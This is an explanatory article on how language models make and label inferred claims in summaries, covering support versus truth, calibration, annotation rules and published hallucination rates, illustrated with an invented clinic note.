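# Inferred claims in AI summaries: how models label their confidence, and whether the labels track accuracy

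## What an inferred claim in a summary is, and what a confidence label on it says

When a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, summarizes a text, it often adds conclusions that the text doesn't state. Some of these inferred claims are correct and others are wrong. The user can ask the model to give each one a confidence label, such as "high", "moderate" or "low". The labels help a reader only if claims labeled "high" turn out to be correct more often than claims labeled "low".

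The text that the model summarises is the source, and a claim is any statement in the summary that a person could check on its own. Suppose that a clinic circulates this note, which will serve as the source:

> The clinic moved booking online in March and closed its phone line on 1 April. Missed appointments fell from 120 in February to 84 in April. Staff say older patients have complained. A second clinic will change over in June if the board agrees.

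Suppose also that a model's summary of the note makes six claims.

| Claim in the summary | How it relates to the note |
|---|---|
| Missed appointments fell from 120 to 84. | Repeats the note |
| Missed appointments fell by 30%. | Sound arithmetic on the note's figures |
| Online booking caused the fall. | Adds a cause that the note does not give |
| Older patients find online booking hard. | Plausible guess from the complaints |
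| The second clinic will switch in June. | Drops the condition about the board |
| The clinic is short of money. | Invented |

### Stated and inferred claims

A stated claim repeats or rephrases something in the source, as the fall from 120 to 84 does. The other five are inferred claims, which the model added and the note does not contain. The June claim is easy to mistake for a stated one because nearly all of its content comes from the note, but in the note the change depends on the board, while in the summary it is an unconditional prediction. With the money claim, a reader can't tell from the sentence whether the model inferred a shortage of funds from the closed phone line or produced the claim with no basis.

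*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a slightly finer distinction. It trains a model to answer questions from several documents and tag each sentence of the answer as Quotation, Compression or Inference, with a pointer to the source sentences behind it. "The clinic replaced phone booking with online booking in the spring" would be a Compression, and still a stated claim, because it merges details from the note without adding anything.

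### When a source supports a claim

An inference can be sound, and the first thing to check is whether the source supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes putting "According to the source" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. A claim that requires arithmetic can pass this test. In the paper's example, a text gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. To accept it, a reader has to add the numbers, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all the times refer to the cinema versions.

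The 30% claim requires less inference, because missed appointments fell by 36 from 120, which is 30%. But a small change in wording would make the claim unsupported. The note gives the number of missed appointments but not the total number booked, so it does not show that "the share of appointments that patients missed fell by 30%".

Language researchers often call this relation entailment. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) defines one text as entailing another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. The reader may use common background knowledge, and the inference can be very probable rather than certain. The relation runs one way. A drop "from 120 to 84" entails a drop "by 30%", but nobody could work out the two figures from the percentage alone.

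The causal claim fails the test because the note only puts two events next to each other, and the clinic may have changed other things between February and April. The June and money claims also fail. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of error in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, as the June claim does with the board's decision. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the document, such as the clinic's finances. The paper does not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations.

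Staff report complaints from the older patients, but the note does not give their subject, and careful readers could disagree about what it was. Online booking and the loss of the phone line are both obvious candidates, and they are slightly different grievances because a patient may manage the website well and still want to talk to someone. The guidelines for building entailment tests told annotators to avoid cases like this, where an inference is somewhat likely but not clearly very likely, but a model writing a summary has no such instruction unless someone gives it one.

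Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, call claims of this type circumstantial inferences. In one of their examples, two people discuss who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, one calls the other "honey", and the summary by OpenAI's GPT-4 refers to "their son". The guess is reasonable, but nothing in the conversation confirms it. The researchers add that the setting changes how much this matters, since inferring from a talk about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes is more serious than inferring that two people are parents. The diabetes inference is hard to class as simply acceptable or unacceptable, and later research has sorted inferences into finer categories of acceptability.

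A hallucinated inference is an inferred claim that the summary presents as following from the source when it does not. The fault lies partly in how the claim is presented, since "Online booking may explain the fall, though the note gives no cause" expresses the same idea as the causal claim but would not mislead readers.

### Supported claims can be false, and unsupported ones true

Support is a relation between two texts, the summary and its source, whereas a claim is factual if it is true in the world. People use the word "hallucination" for both unsupported and false claims. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries for testing how well programs detect hallucinations, uses the word only for unsupported claims. If a source passage states that water has a smell, FaithBench counts a summary that says "water is odorless" as hallucinated, although the sentence is true.

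The clinic's note could contain the same kind of error. If someone mistyped the February figure and patients really missed 102 appointments, the note supports both the stated claim and the 30% claim, but both are false, since the true fall is about 18%. If the clinic's accounts show a large deficit, the money claim is true, but the note supports it no better than before.

Opinions differ on which property a summary should have. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, point out that true additions can give a reader useful background, and Maynez and colleagues would accept correct additions that improve a summary. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, go further, arguing that when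 a system answers questions using retrieved documents, a true statement should not count as a hallucination merely because the documents lack it. Rashkin and colleagues avoid judging truth and treat the quality of the source as a separate matter.

For a document like the clinic's note, it is practical to decide whether the note supports a claim before checking whether the claim is true, because anyone who has the note can judge support. Finding out whether the clinic is short of money requires seeing its accounts.

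### Why a reader would want labels

A summary can state all six claims with equal confidence. A reader could soon tell the claims apart by checking the four-sentence note, but real sources are longer, and most people ask for a summary to avoid reading the source. A board member deciding about the second clinic might well give most weight to the claim that online booking caused the fall, which is one of the weakest of the six.

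Forbidding the model to infer anything would remove the problem, but also some of the summary's value. The percentage is useful, and so is the guess about older patients, as long as the board member knows it is a guess and can ask the staff what the complaints were about. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, similarly argue about factual questions that a properly hedged error is a hypothesis for the reader to consider. They also warn against hedging everything equally, which gives no information about any particular answer. They think honest uncertainty matters more as models improve, because the output becomes harder for users to verify.

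Readers can also use the labels to decide what to do with an answer. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists the options: accept the answer, reject it, look for evidence on the low-confidence claims, or pass the matter to a person.

American intelligence analysts have long worked under a similar rule. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) require them to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion the analyst draws. The causal claim about the clinic is a judgment that rests on the unstated assumption that nothing else changed between February and April. An analyst would have to state that assumption if the argument depended on it.

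A reader therefore needs to know both whether the model inferred a claim and how far to rely on it. The 30% claim is an inference, but it deserves high confidence because it only requires a subtraction. If the summary marks every inference as doubtful, readers will check claims like this one unnecessarily.

### Three meanings of "high confidence"

Suppose the summary contains the line "Online booking caused the fall (high confidence)". The label could mean that the note clearly implies the claim, that the claim is probably true, or that the model assigns a high probability to its own reading of the note. For the same claim, some of these can be true and others false.

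*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) defines its confidence labels by the evidence in the text. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, read what baseball fans wrote about a day at the ballpark and inferred the score out of ten that each fan had given it. "High" meant an explicit rating or clear sentiment, "medium" meant mixed or limited cues, and "low" meant ambiguity. The model labeled its inference "medium" for a fan who called everything great and then complained about paying $40 to park. Hong and colleagues conclude that such a label measures how clear the text is, which they distinguish from the model's internal certainty. By this definition, the causal claim in the clinic summary would be labeled "low".

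A label about truth instead rates how likely the claim is to be correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a prompt that shows a model a multiple-choice question and the model's own earlier answer, then asks it to choose one of ten phrases for the probability that the answer is correct. The phrases run from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). On a similar scale, the causal claim might get a middle rating, because online booking systems may send reminders, and reminders could well reduce missed appointments, regardless of what the note leaves out.

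Yona and colleagues propose that a confidence label should describe the model itself. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. If the model summarized the clinic note twenty times and made the causal claim in nineteen of the summaries, a high-confidence label would be accurate about the model, even though the note contains no cause. Yona and colleagues accept this consequence and call errors that a model makes with real confidence "honest mistakes".

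Support and truth are connected, and Fadeeva and colleagues write the connection down as an equation:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(not supported) × P(true if not supported)

In an invented example, there is a 0.4 chance that the note supports the claim about older patients. The claim has a 0.9 chance of being true if the note supports it and a 0.6 chance if the note does not, because many older people struggle with websites. The probability that the claim is true is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.72. A label for support would be 0.4 and a label for truth would be 0.72, so a reader who confused the two would be badly misled. Most of the difference comes from general knowledge about older people, from which the board can learn little about this clinic's patients.

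The phrase "supported by evidence" does not always make clear which meaning applies. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* defines confidence as the probability that evidence supports a claim, but the checking step may use another language model, retrieved documents or a web search. The note alone does not support the money claim, but the clinic's published accounts might strongly support it if a web search found them.

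Professional assessment writers have met the same confusion. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets rules for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Under these rules, "confidence" reflects the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees, and authors must not treat it as a probability. Probabilities have a separate scale, on which "likely" means at least 66%. ODNI likewise forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A model told only to "add a confidence label" has no such rule to follow, so whoever writes the instruction has to choose a meaning and tell readers what it is.

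### Calibration and discrimination

Once the meaning of a label is fixed, labels can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove correct. For example, nine in ten claims labeled with 90% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the labels separate correct claims from incorrect ones, regardless of the numbers attached. The definition of "correct" has to match the meaning of the label. The causal claim is an error if the label is about whether the source supports the claim, but may not be if the label is about whether the claim is true.

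Suppose a model labels 30 inferred claims, ten each as high, moderate and low confidence. Its instructions define high as 90% likely to be correct, moderate as 70% and low as 50%. Someone then checks all 30 claims.

| Label | Correct claims promised | Correct claims found |
|---|---|---|
| High | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Moderate | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Low | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

These labels rank the claims well. A reader with time to check only ten should check those labeled "low", nine of which are wrong. But the labels overstate accuracy at every level. Together they imply 21 correct claims, when only 13 are correct, and a reader who took "moderate" to mean a 70% chance of being correct would find that more than half of those claims are wrong.

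A model can also be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination, like the one Yona and colleagues describe, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. On the clinic summary, a strict reader would find that the note supports two of the six claims, so a model that wrote "one chance in three" beside each claim would be perfectly calibrated. The board member still wouldn't know which two to believe. Someone who knows the record in the table can learn to read "moderate" as 40%, but can't find the errors from a label that is the same on every claim.

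## Deciding which inferences a summary may draw

Suppose a model labels the claim "Older patients find online booking hard" as high-confidence. One annotator (a person who marks claims as correct or incorrect) might accept the claim as common sense, while another might reject it because the clinic's note does not give the subject of the complaints. They would then disagree about whether the label was accurate. Before anyone can score labels, somebody has to decide which inferences count as correct and write down the rules so that different people can apply them in the same way.

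### Benign and unwanted additions

The annotators for *FaithBench* marked each suspect phrase in a summary with one of these categories:

- **Questionable:** people could disagree about whether the phrase is a hallucination at all. For example, a source has a train running 2 hours 45 minutes late, and the summary makes it "almost 3 hours".
- **Benign:** the source does not contain the addition, but common sense, world knowledge or reasoning backs it, and a reader would accept or welcome it. One source gives the share of minority students at a university and the number of countries its international students come from, and the summary concludes that the student body is diverse.
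- **Unwanted:** the phrase either contradicts the source or adds something that neither the source nor general knowledge supports. If the source is "I ate the pizza", a summary in which the writer threw the pizza away contradicts it. If the writer only ordered a pizza, "The pizza is yummy" is unsupported.

For FaithBench, eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled 750 summaries that ten models had written of the same 75 passages. Two or three annotators labelled each summary independently and then discussed their differences, but they did not have to agree. FaithBench reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was sometimes as low as 0 before the discussions. Afterwards it was 0.749 for distinguishing consistent summaries from unwanted ones, 0.679 when "benign" was added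 as a third category, and 0.582 when "questionable" was added instead.

The choice of categories also changes how models compare. In FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B both produced unwanted hallucinations in 48% of their summaries. If questionable and benign additions also count as errors, the rates are 83% for Claude and 68% for Llama. These models are now old, and the rates do not describe ordinary summaries because FaithBench selected passages on which automatic checkers disagreed (the best checker scored 62%, where guessing scores 50%). But anyone choosing between two models today would still have to decide which additions count as errors.

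### A ruling as a series of questions

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that a category such as "benign" leaves too much to the annotator's judgment. In one FaithBench case, the passage describes the 46th year of the Booker Prize and the summary gives the year as 2014. Every annotator marked the summary consistent, although a reader needs outside knowledge to work out the date from the passage.

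Ding and colleagues replace the categories with a decision tree. The annotator first asks whether the sentence contains any fact to check, and then whether the document alone implies the sentence. If the document does imply it, the annotator asks whether everything in the sentence has an equivalent in the document. If not, the annotator asks whether the document contradicts the sentence, and whether the document and outside knowledge together imply it. Knowledge of the language does not count as outside knowledge.

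| Category | Condition | Example for the clinic's note |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | The document implies the sentence and contains an equivalent of every part | Missed appointments fell from 120 to 84. |
| Implicitly-Supported | The document implies the sentence, but some part has no equivalent | Missed appointments fell by 30%. |
| Out-Dependent | Only the document and outside knowledge together imply the sentence | The phone line closed on April Fools' Day. |
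| Contradicting | The document implies that the sentence is false | The phone line closed in May. |
| Fabricated | The document does not contradict the sentence, but outside knowledge cannot complete the inference | The clinic is short of money. |

Another category, Ambiguous, covers sentences with more than one reading. "The clinic closed its phone line after moving booking online in March" is correct if booking moved in March, and wrong if the phone line closed in March. An annotator who chooses Out-Dependent has to cite a reliable web page for the missing knowledge, so a colleague can check the decision.

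Under the guidelines, a summary may also repeat without hedging what a clearly identified source reported, but if the document attributes a claim to an anonymous source, the summary has to keep the uncertainty. The clinic summary may therefore say "Older patients have complained", because the staff reported it. If the note had attributed the complaints only to "some people", the same sentence would be unsupported.

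Two annotators applied the tree to 2,044 sentences from model summaries. They judged 74% faithful (61% explicitly supported and 13% implicitly), about 15% contradictory or fabricated, and 9% Out-Dependent. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. Its error rate is 22% if that 16% counts as errors and 6% if it doesn't.

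The tree is weakest on claims that are probable but not certain. Even combined with common knowledge about websites and old age, the note doesn't imply that this clinic's older patients find online booking hard. That claim is therefore Fabricated under the definitions, as is the claim about money, although most readers would find the claim about booking much more reasonable.

### Circumstantial inference

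Ferracane and colleagues created a separate category, circumstantial inference, for guesses like this. They asked GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model, to summarize everyday conversations from two collections, one of chats that linguists invented and one of spoken dialogues. Two professional fact-checkers marked the parts of each summary that misrepresented the conversation or lacked evidence in it, and a linguist on the research team then sorted the errors by type.

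In one conversation, Peyton asks Cameron for a video game and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton "their daughter", though "honey" would suit a wife equally well. A human listener might fill the gap the same way, because people leave out what they both already know, and a father would have no reason to mention that he was talking to his daughter.

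About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca, against 1% for BART, an older model trained specifically to summarize. Newer models have superseded GPT-4 and Alpaca, so the rates are out of date, but the contrast with BART still suggests models that understand conversations better also make more guesses that an annotator can't simply mark right or wrong.

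People find these relationships hard to infer too. *Who Are They to Each Other?* (2026) asked native speakers to work out how the speakers in a conversation were related, and agreement was low throughout. It was lowest for people who had only the text, as a summarizer working from a transcript does, and highest for those who heard the audio. However, the samples were modest, and different people worked on each format.

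### Support comes in degrees

Most entailment datasets label each pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where "neutral" means that the first sentence neither establishes nor rules out the second. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) divides entailment into explicit entailment, which follows from the wording through synonyms or grammar, and implied entailment, which needs another step, such as reasoning or world knowledge. Implied entailments make up only 9.33% of SNLI and 3.68% of MNLI, two widely used datasets, so these contain few examples of the inferences that matter most in a summary.

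Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, replaced the categories of entailment, neutral and contradiction with probabilities. They took 61,597 sentence pairs from SNLI, asked two or three people per pair how likely the second sentence was given the first, and averaged the answers. Given "A man is singing into a microphone", people put the chance that he is performing a song at 95%, that he is performing on stage at 84%, that he is in a bar at 14%, and that he is singing the national anthem in a crowded stadium at 0.6%. SNLI labels all four neutral. It labels as entailment the inference that a boy hitting a ball with a bat is playing in a baseball game, which people rated at 78%. Across the training data, the average rating was 93% for entailment, 43% for neutral and 2% for contradiction.

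These ratings measure how likely a claim is to be true rather than how well the source supports it, but they can help separate guesses from inventions, which Ding and colleagues' tree groups together. An annotator can give the claim about older patients a high probability and the claim about money a low one. A yes-or-no verdict then requires a cutoff. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025), which trains models to estimate such probabilities, ties "highly likely" to about 0.9 and "moderately likely" to about 0.7 in its instructions for writing examples. Either value could be used as the cutoff.

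But an average can hide disagreement. If ten people rate the chance that a claim follows, their average is 60% whether all ten answer 60% or six are certain that it follows and four are certain that it doesn't. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) makes the same distinction between one uncertain inference and several definite but conflicting ones.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested how often people divide into groups with different judgments about an inference. They had 50 people rate each sentence pair, drawn from five collections, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for each pair should form a single bell curve around the right answer.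 Most did, but for 20% of pairs a second curve had substantial weight. Models that allowed extra curves generally predicted held-out ratings at least as well as a single curve did.

In a further test, raters disagreed more when they had more to read. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for sentences, and 0.56 for a sentence judged against a whole paragraph. Fatigue from longer reading may explain some of this increase. But the measure of separate camps was also higher for sentences and paragraphs than for words, and random inattention would not produce camps. Most summaries have sources longer than a paragraph, so their annotators will probably disagree at least as much, although this experiment did not use summaries.

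People disagree most about which content can be inferred, which is also where a rule is most needed. In *X-PARADE* (2023), annotators compared paragraphs in different languages and marked what was the same, what was new and what a reader could infer. They agreed strongly on "same" and "new" but much less on "inferable". Some annotators missed an inference and marked the content as new, and others found it so direct that they marked it as the same.

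### Judging claims one at a time

Annotators who judge a whole summary may accept a bad inference because the rest is good. Most faithfulness tests count a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence should be labeled unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined whether human labels follow that definition.

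Since the benchmarks had one label per text, Zhang and colleagues used five language models to judge each sentence. They combined the verdicts for each text in two ways: the minimum, which is 0 if any sentence fails, and the mean, which is 0.67 if one sentence in three fails. They compared each score with the human label. If annotators applied the definition and the models were reasonably accurate, the minimum should match the human labels better than the mean. They also looked for texts labeled faithful in which all five models had found a bad sentence, and checked some of those sentences by hand.

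| Benchmark | Models for which the mean matched better | "Faithful" texts with a sentence all five models rejected | Rejected sentences confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The two benchmarks with the clearest results are the least suitable for studying how people judge summaries. Nobody judged the summaries in HaluEval, which assumes that published news summaries are faithful and uses ChatGPT to write unfaithful versions. AggreFact-Other consists largely of claims and answers to questions, and the program that split them into sentences often broke them into fragments. The evidence from AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm is mixed. Zhang and colleagues argue from a simulation that a small gap can hide a large bias. In the simulation,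 the mean leads by only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN even when annotators average in 60% of cases.

A follow-up experiment is more convincing. The researchers took two collections of summaries whose sentences people had labeled individually, and split each sentence into smaller claims. The mean matched the human labels better for all five models on both collections. The models unanimously rejected some part of 13.9% of the sentences people had labeled "faithful" in TofuEval and 9.8% of those in MSumBench. A person checked ten of the rejected sentences from each collection and confirmed errors in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. If those proportions held for all the rejected sentences, about one "faithful" sentence in twenty would contain an error, though twenty checks are too few for a firm estimate.

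One confirmed error closely resembles the claim that the second clinic will switch in June. A summary states that a city will provide a 10.4-acre parcel for housing, but the source reports only a recommendation to approve the terms. The parcel, its size and its purpose are correct, so an annotator reading quickly could easily miss that the decision was still pending.

### Strict and permissive rules

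A strict rule allows a summary to include only what the text states and what must follow from it. A permissive rule also allows conclusions that the text and common knowledge make likely. Researchers have disagreed about which rule to use since soon after the first tests for entailment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount that Zaenen and colleagues asked in 2005 for precise limits on the use of world knowledge, and that Manning replied in 2006 that annotators should judge as people naturally do.

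The case for strictness is strongest where a wrong inference could do harm and the reader is unlikely to check it. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarizing clinical records, goes further than the strict rule above. Its checking prompt accepts only what the record states explicitly and unambiguously, and rejects anything that requires inference or medical knowledge. For summaries of financial texts, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) counts invented causes, conclusions beyond the text and missing qualifiers as hallucinations. It counts a summary as hallucinated if either of two GPT-4.1 judgments finds a problem. Strictness also makes sense when the person requesting the summary has forbidden inference, as Vectara, the company behind FaithBench, does in its prompt.

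But a rule as narrow as AgenticSum's is useless for testing confidence labels on inferred claims. It counts every inferred claim as incorrect, even the 30% fall, so a model could get a perfect score by labeling them all "low". A strict rule must accept at least sound arithmetic and other necessary consequences, so that the test includes both correct and incorrect inferences.

Supporters of a permissive rule point out that readers often want conclusions. Ferracane and colleagues think circumstantial inferences can be useful when a conversation is unclear. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reports a similar finding outside summarization. People who were shown what a model had inferred about them from their own ChatGPT histories often found the inferences interesting or useful, but objected to those that misrepresented them or went beyond the purpose for which they had shared the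 information. A board member might likewise welcome a guess about why older patients complained but object to one about which patients were confused.

The main drawback of a permissive rule is that the verdict depends on who the annotators are. Ding and colleagues give the example of a golfer who "wore a green jacket", which only people who follow golf would understand to mean that the golfer won the Masters Tournament. A permissive rule therefore needs more annotators, and they should resemble the intended readers. The permissive rule suits an internal briefing like the clinic's, whose readers can ask the staff about a doubtful point. The strict rule is safer for a medical record or for a summary that will circulate without its source.

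### An annotation guide for the clinic summary

The following steps let annotators apply both rules in one pass, which is useful when the readers' needs are not yet clear.

1. Choose the rule and any cutoff before looking at the model's confidence labels, and hide the labels from the annotators so that they don't influence the verdicts.
2. Split each sentence into claims, and keep conditions, hedges and attributions with the claims they belong to.
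3. If the source states the claim, accept it under either rule.
4. If the source does not state the claim but it must be true whenever the source is, accept it under either rule and record it as inferred.
5. If the source contradicts the claim, or gives only a weaker or conditional version, reject it under either rule.
6. For any other claim, estimate how likely it is given the source and common knowledge, and write down the knowledge used. Reject it under the strict rule. Under the permissive rule, accept it at 0.7 or above.
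7. Have at least two people answer separately and then compare reasons. If they still disagree, record both verdicts.

The table shows plausible verdicts for the six claims, with AgenticSum's narrower standard for comparison.

| Claim | Explicit statements only | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments fell from 120 to 84. | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Missed appointments fell by 30%. | Reject | Accept | Accept |
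| Online booking caused the fall. | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Older patients find online booking hard. | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| The second clinic will switch in June. | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| The clinic is short of money. | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The claim about older patients only narrowly passes the permissive rule, because its estimated chance of being true was 0.72 in the earlier example. A cutoff of 0.9 would exclude it. The causal claim falls below the cutoff here, but an annotator who gives more weight to booking reminders might rate it above 0.7, and step 7 would then apply. The June claim fails at step 5, no matter how likely the board is to agree.

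Suppose the model labeled the 30% claim and the claim about older patients "high", and the other three inferred claims "low". If only explicit statements count, neither "high" claim is correct. One is correct under the strict rule, and both are under the permissive rule, so the accuracy of the "high" claims would be 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on the rule.

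## How often summaries say more than their sources

Error rates for summaries depend on what counts as an error and on the unit researchers count. Rates per claim, per sentence and per summary can differ severalfold for the same text. Recent studies report rates from about 1.5% to more than 40%, and differences between models explain only part of that range.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara ranks language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported material. Its current leaderboard, launched in November 2025, uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport. Vectara instructs each model to use only the information in the passage and adds "Do not infer." Its checker, a program called HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary counts as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5, regardless of how many unsupported phrases it contains.

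At launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Several larger and more capable models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, exceeded 10%. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, reached 13.6%. Rates were higher for long articles and for technical ones, such as a page from a chip's reference manual. They were also much higher than on Vectara's previous leaderboard, which used 1,000 easier articles and no longer separated the best models. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

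Vectara leaves out articles that a model declines to summarize, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing the hard ones. To guard against this, the company publishes each model's answer rate and limits its chart of the 25 best models to those that answered at least 95% of the time.

Vectara sells HHEM, and its launch announcement ends by offering the checker to customers, so the company gains if readers believe leading models hallucinate often. Outsiders can't repeat the test exactly because the articles are private. Vectara also runs a second leaderboard, FaithJudge. Tamber, Bao and colleagues present it in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* as a response to the limits of existing checkers.

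Because the prompt tells models not to infer, the leaderboard's rate measures how often they add something despite that instruction, and many of the additions may be correct. For example, a model that wrote "Missed appointments fell by 30%" in its summary of the clinic's note would have disobeyed the prompt, although the arithmetic is sound.

### Do reasoning models infer more?

Many of the models above 10% are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Vectara had noticed a similar pattern on its old leaderboard. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. The gap was much smaller between OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at 2.4%, and GPT-4o, at 1.5%.

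In *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, Vectara tested whether R1's reasoning introduces its errors. The company gave V3 the reasoning that R1 had written about each article and asked V3 to write the summary. If the reasoning were the cause, V3's hallucination rate should have risen, but it fell slightly, to 3.3%. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered its rate to 1.5%. Vectara suspects that something in R1's training makes it "overhelp" by adding seemingly relevant facts.

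Five annotators then read 50 pairs of summaries in which the checker had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. They also marked which hallucinations were benign in FaithBench's sense.

| Model | Summaries with a hallucination | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

Benign additions accounted for almost all of the difference between the models. R1 described *Weekly Idol* as a South Korean show, for instance, and wrote "cannabis" where an article mentioned only plants in a "grow house". A model can therefore have a much higher hallucination rate without making many more harmful errors, though the sample can't show how common benign additions are overall, because Vectara chose only pairs on which the checker's verdicts differed.

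*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) found evidence against a general link between reasoning and unsupported claims. It compared three reasoning models with GPT-4.1 on eight collections that included news, conversations, scientific papers and novels. GPT-5 had the best average score on two automatic measures of faithfulness. But GPT-4.1 is a different model, so its lower scores may have causes other than a lack of reasoning. The paper also found that letting a reasoning model reason at greater length could make its summaries less consistent with the source.

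A cleaner test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model, as *HalluWorld* (2026) did using questions about material supplied to the model rather than summaries. Extended thinking cut Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions it could answer by careful reading, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about causes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The researchers hypothesize that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps. If the same is true of summaries, reasoning would make stated claims more reliable and causal inferences less so, and a single hallucination rate could hide both effects.

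### Medical summaries

The lowest rate comes from a study of clinical notes. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The researchers work for Tortus AI and tested the company's own system for generating documents.

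Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, gave two OpenAI models doctors' notes from 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. They asked the models to write discharge summaries and told them not to add anything. Two emergency doctors in training checked each summary against its note and found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries by GPT-4 and 64% of those by the older GPT-3.5, though both models are now long out of date.

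Reviewers described 48 hallucinations by GPT-4. In 15, the model filled a gap where the hospital had removed identifying details from the note. Another 27 concerned what should happen after the visit, such as appointments that nobody had arranged or advice about when to come back. Emergency doctors often give such advice, so the model was probably adding what a discharge summary usually contains. Only two concerned a diagnosis or the cause of a symptom.

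Ordinary notes don't have redacted gaps, so the rate in normal use could be lower. If each of those 15 errors was the only one in its summary, removing them would reduce the rate from 42% to 27%. Most of the hallucinations had little potential for harm, and the average harm score was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 7. In the worst case, which scored 6, the summary filled a redacted gap with vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had a migraine.

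*Faithful by Design* (Robert Williams, July 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on summaries of clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts told the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data instead of inferring it. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six qualities. The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, followed by factual accuracy at 2.29.

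An average score of 1.55 means that between 45% and about 73% of the summaries scored 1, the score for a clear unsupported claim. The lower figure assumes that no summary scored 3, and the higher figure assumes that none scored 2. Even this range is uncertain, because it comes from one annotator's scores for 51 summaries.

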